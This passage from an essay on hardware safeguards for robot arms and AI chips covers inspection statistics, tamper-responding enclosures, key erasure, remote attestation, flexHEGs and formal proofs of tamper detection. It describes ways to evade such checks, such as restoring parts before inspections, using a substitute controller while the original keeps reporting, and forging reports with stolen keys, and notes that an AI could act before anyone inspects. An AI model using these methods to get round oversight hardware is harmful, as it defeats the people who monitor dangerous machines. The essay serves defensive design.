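These numbers are illustrative, but they make it possible to compare improvements.

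| Change | Chance of detection in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 7.2% |
| Every bypass leaves a trace | 8.0% |
| Inspectors recognise every trace | 9.0% |
| Inspectors visit half of the arms | 36% |
| Inspectors recognise only half of the traces | 4.5% |
| Owner restores the arm before visits, so only 20% of bypasses leave a trace | 1.6% |

A better seal can raise the figure only to 8%, because nobody inspects 90% of the arms. The last row matters when the owner can bypass the check with a plug, because he can reconnect the original part as soon as the inspector makes an appointment.

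The chance of detection rises if the bypass stays in place for several years. An arm with a trace has a 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% chance of discovery each year, so the chance of detection after *n* years is 0.9 × (1 − 0.92^*n*). This gives 31% after five years and 51% after ten. It cannot exceed 90%, because one bypass in ten leaves no trace.

If the bypass is worth 500 euros a year to an owner who considers only money, the fine has to exceed 500/0.072, or about 6,900 euros, to deter him. But an AI that needs the arm for a single harmful movement can make that movement months before anyone visits.

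Inspectors also suspect arms that have no bypass. Johnston and Garcia say that an inspector who misses fewer attacks usually makes more false accusations. Suppose 100 of 10,000 arms have a bypass and inspectors visit 1,000 arms, including 10 of those 100. They will catch about 7. If they also wrongly suspect 2% of the other 990, they will accuse about 20 innocent owners, so nearly three quarters of the accusations will be false. The maker could reduce the harm by having a laboratory examine each suspect arm before anyone accuses its owner.

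### Enclosures that sense intrusion

An ordinary seal has to preserve evidence of tampering until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to hide the evidence or fit a counterfeit seal. Johnston's alternative is the "anti-evidence" seal. The installer stores information in it, and the seal erases that information when it detects tampering. To hide the tampering, the intruder would have to restore information he may never have had. Johnston's team built nearly two dozen prototypes of these seals.

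Key erasure, also called zeroisation, applies the same principle to a cryptographic key. The US government's standard for devices that hold such keys, FIPS 140-3, has four levels. In outline, their physical requirements are:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show signs of tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, and circuits that erase the keys when someone opens a cover |
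| 4 | Sensors that detect penetration from any direction and trigger erasure, plus protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

Few products reach the top level. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne counted four in April 2025, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although someone had broken an older IBM model. The makers publish little about how the protection works, so outsiders have trouble judging it. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but they can't estimate the cost per device.

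One common design has a fine conductor that winds back and forth around the whole enclosure. A circuit continuously measures the conductor's resistance or capacitance, which changes if a drill or blade damages it. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, sudden temperature changes and disturbances in the supply voltage. A battery keeps them all running when the device is unplugged.

The maker of an arm has to decide whether it should erase its key when the battery runs down. If it does, a laboratory that leaves the arm in a cupboard for several years may never be able to start it again, but if it keeps the key, an owner can disable the sensors by waiting for the battery to run down.

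A cover can avoid this problem if its own physical properties generate the key. Random variation in manufacturing gives each cover's conductor slightly different electrical properties. The device measures these properties when it starts and calculates the key from them, so it doesn't need to store the key while it is off. If someone has drilled through the cover, the measurements change and the device calculates the wrong key. Engineers call such a component a physically unclonable function.

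Petrie and Aarne point out two weaknesses. Calculating the key may take seconds, while an active sensor can respond within about a millisecond. The key also has to pass through the device's circuits whenever it is used, and an attacker with suitable equipment might read it there. They suggest laying out the enclosure so that nobody can reach those circuits without destroying the cover first. A designer could also add active sensors, but the device would then need a battery again.

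### Radio sensing and false alarms

*Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2022) proposed using radio waves to monitor the inside of a whole computer. A transmitter sends a signal that bounces off the walls and components before it reaches a receiver. A foreign object changes the reflections, so the received signal no longer matches the one recorded when the case was intact. The method needs no special wall, so it is attractive for machines with awkward shapes.

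The prototype detected metal probes. Petrie and Aarne caution that nobody had tested it with other materials, and a plastic tool would probably disturb the signal less. Halfacree reports in *This Computer System Protects Itself Against Physical Intrusion* that the method also works with cheap radio hardware, but detects less. Changes in temperature and humidity could cause false alarms, which the researchers hoped to reduce with machine learning.

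CASA's *When the hardware traps criminals*, an account from the German research group behind the work, reports that a company already uses the technology to protect components of critical infrastructure, and lists service robots among the possible applications. A robot's joint may be harder to protect than a computer, however, because it warms up whenever it works, its gears move, and its shaft and cables have to pass through the housing. Shaygan Tabar, Kortz and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, added a surface that can change how it reflects the radio waves. The system can then examine the same interior with many different reflection patterns, and an attacker would have to avoid disturbing any of them.

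A sensor that works all year needs an extremely low false alarm rate. At one measurement per second, it takes about 31.5 million measurements a year. With one false alarm per million measurements, each arm would erase its key about 32 times a year. With one per billion, each arm would do so about once in 32 years, but a maker with 10,000 arms in use would still have to deal with about 315 false erasures a year.

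Requiring several abnormal measurements in a row would reduce false alarms if the errors were independent. But a hot afternoon affects every measurement for hours, so this works better against random noise than against weather. It also gives an intruder a few more seconds before the device responds.

The designer could let a weak signal trigger a warning and reserve erasure for a strong one. That again requires somebody to receive the warning and act on it.

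### What erasure does to a motor

Suppose the arm's controller holds a key that it uses to sign setpoints, and the drives reject any setpoint without a valid signature. If the owner drills into the controller's housing, the sensors detect the drill and the controller erases the key. The drives then reject every setpoint, so the arm no longer moves.

Erasing the keys would end an attack on a bank, because the thief wants the keys. But the arm's owner wants the arm to move, and its undamaged motors will still work if he fits a new controller and six new drives that don't check signatures.

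Erasure still makes the bypass more expensive. With the invented prices used earlier, a new controller costs 1,000 euros, and a specialist charges another 1,000 to extract the key from the old one. If the extraction succeeds, the owner has spent 2,000 euros on a controller that the original drives accept commands from. If erasure makes extraction impossible, he has to replace the drives as well, and the new controller and drives together cost 2,800 euros. So erasure adds 800 euros to the price of the cheapest bypass in this example.

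Erasure matters more if all the maker's arms share one key, because a stolen key would then work on every arm. But an attacker who ruins one controller can buy another and try again.

Destroying a device's materials or parts might be more useful than erasing its key. Tegmark and Omohundro propose that a machine destroy dangerous chemicals or biological materials when it detects an intrusion. This could suit a DNA synthesiser, which can't work without the chemicals in its bottles, though an attacker could refill them. They also mention fuses that disable hardware. The designer of a robot arm could put the motor inside the protected enclosure and have the device damage the motor's windings when someone opens it, much like the weak links in nuclear weapons. The owner would then have to replace the whole joint.

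Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that anyone who can trigger the destruction can use it as a weapon. A disgruntled employee with a drill could disable every arm in a laboratory in an afternoon without defeating any of the checks. A technician could do it by accident, because a sensor can't distinguish a repair from an attack. The maker could give her a code that suspends the response while she works, but an attacker who stole the code could suspend it too.

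An arm that loses its key mid-movement should also complete a controlled stop before the drives shut down, and the designer has to make sure an intruder can't use that delay.

### Who notices a missing report?

Visits are expensive, so the maker might use remote attestation to check the arm's software from a distance. A remote computer sends the arm a random number so that an old report can't be replayed, just as with answers from a paired part. Protected hardware in the arm hashes the loaded software, combines the hash with the random number, and signs the result with a secret key. The remote computer verifies the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software.

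Altering the checker changes the hash, but if the owner replaces the whole controller, no valid report arrives. Only someone expecting a report at a particular time would notice that the checker is missing. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest that a protected AI chip should frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that someone should investigate any chip that misses a scheduled signal.

An arm can also stop reporting because its owner has unplugged it or moved it out of network range. Suppose a maker investigates every arm that sends no report for a month. If 300 of its 10,000 customers put their arms away for that long each year, and another 100 fit a substitute controller, three quarters of the arms it investigates will be in storage.

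Like the planning computer, the original controller could sit on a shelf and keep sending accurate reports while a substitute drove the arm. Reports from the drives would help more, particularly if they included how far each motor had turned. A laboratory that uses its arm every day would then have reason to be suspicious if the drives reported no movement for a week. Someone with a stolen signing key, like those that TEE.fail recovered, could forge all of these reports.

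Someone also needs a reason to act on the reports. The maker may not want to pursue its own customers. An insurer that pays for injuries has a stronger motive, and a laboratory's safety officer knows which arms should be working on a given day. Another machine could also enforce the requirement. For example, a cabinet of vials could stay locked until it received a valid report from the arm, so an owner whose report was missing would immediately lose access to the vials. Tegmark and Omohundro similarly expect networks of devices to detect intrusion better than single devices. An owner working alone in his garage has no insurer, safety officer or cabinet checking the reports.

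### Protecting AI chips

The most detailed recent plan that combines these methods is for AI chips, not machines that move. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would let an AI developer prove to a regulator or a foreign government how it used its chips without revealing details of its models. The design adds a small computer, called the guarantee processor, that checks what the chip is doing, and a secure enclosure that protects both from tampering.

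Petrie and Aarne base the kind of protection on what the developer has to show or has promised. If a developer only has to show how it used its chips in the past, evidence of tampering is enough, because inspectors can find the altered chips later. If it has promised not to use them in some way in future, such evidence would come too late, so the enclosure must disable the chip before anyone can bypass the check. The options include a capacitor that sends a destructive voltage through the chip, tiny built-in switches that change permanently, and a reactive material that burns the chip's surface.

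In the version they consider most robust, the guarantee processor controls the only path for data into the chip. This is complete mediation for data. Encryption makes it practical because a chip can't use data that it has no key to decrypt, whereas a motor's windings need no key to use electric current.

Seals also work much better for AI chips than for robot arms, because training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips. Suppose someone has altered 1,000 of the 10,000 chips in a data centre, and inspectors examine 100 at random. Each chip they examine has a 10% chance of being altered, so with the same probabilities as before for leaving and recognising a trace, each inspection has a 7.2% chance of revealing the tampering. The chance that all 100 inspections miss it is 0.928^100, or about 0.06%. Someone who needs only one altered robot arm has only a 7.2% chance of being caught in a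 year.

A disabled AI chip is also harder to replace than a motor drive, since only a few companies make the most advanced ones. But some AI chips produce up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure has to let air or liquid through without letting tools in. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through a metal foam that blocks any straight path, with radio sensors to detect changes in the foam's shape.

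Much of this is still at the design stage. Petrie and Aarne mention one prototype, which measures a chip's power consumption in fine detail to help verify what the chip is doing. That measurement is hard to falsify without physical changes, but the prototype does not test whether an enclosure can keep out a determined intruder.

### Can anyone prove that a device detects every attack?

All the evidence so far comes from people trying to defeat particular devices. Johnston and Garcia argue that every security device has several vulnerabilities, and that testers never know whether they have found the best attack. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that testing can't be enough. They want a proof that a device will detect "*every* physically possible attack". The device might have sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields, and a precise rule for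 when to warn other devices and when to erase its secrets.

A small part of such a proof is easy. Suppose parallel conductors run through the wall of a housing, with gaps of 0.2 millimetres between them. Any round hole wider than 0.2 millimetres must touch at least one conductor. If the device erases its key whenever something damages a conductor, every drill wider than 0.2 millimetres that goes through the wall will trigger the erasure.

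That theorem doesn't cover a thinner drill, or an X-ray image taken without making a hole. The designer can add each of these attacks to the model and prove that another sensor detects it. A proof can show that the device detects every attack in the model. To conclude that it detects every physically possible attack, the designer must also show that the model includes them all, and only knowledge of the physical world can support that.

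Tegmark and Omohundro give a general argument for requiring proof. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. So if a safety property has no proof, some model must violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find the violation. The argument is convincing for a program whose axioms describe the computer exactly, but weaker for a metal housing. The model that violates the property may describe a housing unlike the real one, and an attack on the real housing may use an effect that the axioms leave out.

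Andrew Dickson's main objection to the proposal is the second of these points. He argues that proofs concern symbols, and that no engineered system in use today has a proof of how it will behave in the physical world. Engineers formally checked the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they didn't prove that the landing would succeed or even that a transistor wouldn't fail.

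He also asks how anyone would know that a particular machine matches the one described in the proof. The theorem about drills assumes gaps of 0.2 millimetres everywhere. If the factory leaves a wider gap in one corner, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to that housing. An inspector can't open the housing to check without triggering the erasure. The maker could cut open a random sample of finished housings, which would give good evidence about the rest but not a proof.

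Omohundro replies that engineers can design machines to make the proofs possible, so they don't have to prove things about arbitrary machines or simulate every detail. He gives the example of a weight on a spring, whose energy stays constant if there is no friction. If the spring has stiffness *k* and the total energy is *E*, the weight can never move further than √(2*E*/*k*) from its resting position. With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and an energy of 1 joule, the limit is 10 centimetres.

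He adds that known physics covers everything that happens at the energies found in ordinary life, so a designer can calculate how much energy an attacker would need to escape the model. In the spring example, the bound holds for all time, but only if nobody pushes the weight. Tampering with a device amounts to pushing the weight, so the theorem would have to cover every push below a stated energy. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that someone who uses enough energy can probably destroy any device, so they want the wider system to survive losing one.

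Other critics reply that knowing the basic laws doesn't give engineers a reliable way to derive the behaviour of steel or water from them. Engineers instead measure materials and add a margin of safety. Omohundro partly concedes this, noting that an adversary might alter how a factory makes a steel beam so that the beam fails where the engineer's model predicts it will hold. He concludes that the models must include such weaknesses too. The model then grows each time someone thinks of another weakness, as a list of attacks does.

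Some supporters of formal verification treat a proof as one layer of defence among several, because it can rule out mismatches between a program and its specification but not between the specification and the world. For the arm, that would mean proving that the checker's program is correct and that erasure follows every alarm, while testing the sensors by attacking them.

### A bet on an unpickable lock

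*Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) proposes projects that might show whether the wider approach works, including a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. A lock is a good test because it is small, has no software, and is easy for outsiders to attack. In many locks, a tool in the keyhole can reach the parts that check the key. Omohundro suggested separating the part that senses the key's pattern from the part that checks it.

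Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, doubted that anyone would succeed. He offered to bet up to $10,000 at odds of up to 10 to 1, and Ben Goldhaber wanted to accept. Hatfield-Dodds proposed these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has produced a formally verified design for a mechanical lock, if the proof doesn't show that nobody can pick it mechanically, or if fewer than three matching copies exist.
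- If the lock exists by then, Goldhaber wins at the end of 2027 provided that experts have made credible attempts to pick it and failed. Hatfield-Dodds wins if one of them succeeds.
- If it is unclear whether anyone made the lock, or no expert made a credible attempt, each gives half his stake to a charity they both accept.

Goldhaber agreed to most of this but questioned the need for three copies, since even one prototype would be an important experiment. Hatfield-Dodds answered that a lock people can make only once has little practical use, and that testers need spares in case they damage one. He also wanted the design to allow at least a thousand different keys, and he wanted testers to have the design in advance so that the lock's security couldn't depend on keeping it secret.

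They never fully defined picking. One participant asked whether it would count if someone built a special device that opened the lock in a way nobody had thought of. Another replied that a sound definition was a large part of the problem, and that an independent arbiter should decide whether the proof had used one. Listing every attack on a housing poses the same difficulty, though a lock has far fewer parts.

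Goldhaber later put his probability of success below 10%. He had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months, and none had, though he didn't concede. At odds of 10 to 1, betting on the lock is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 9%, so his new estimate left him with little or no advantage. The first deadline is the end of December 2026. By early October nobody seemed to have announced a verified design, let alone three copies of the lock, so Hatfield-Dodds will probably win.
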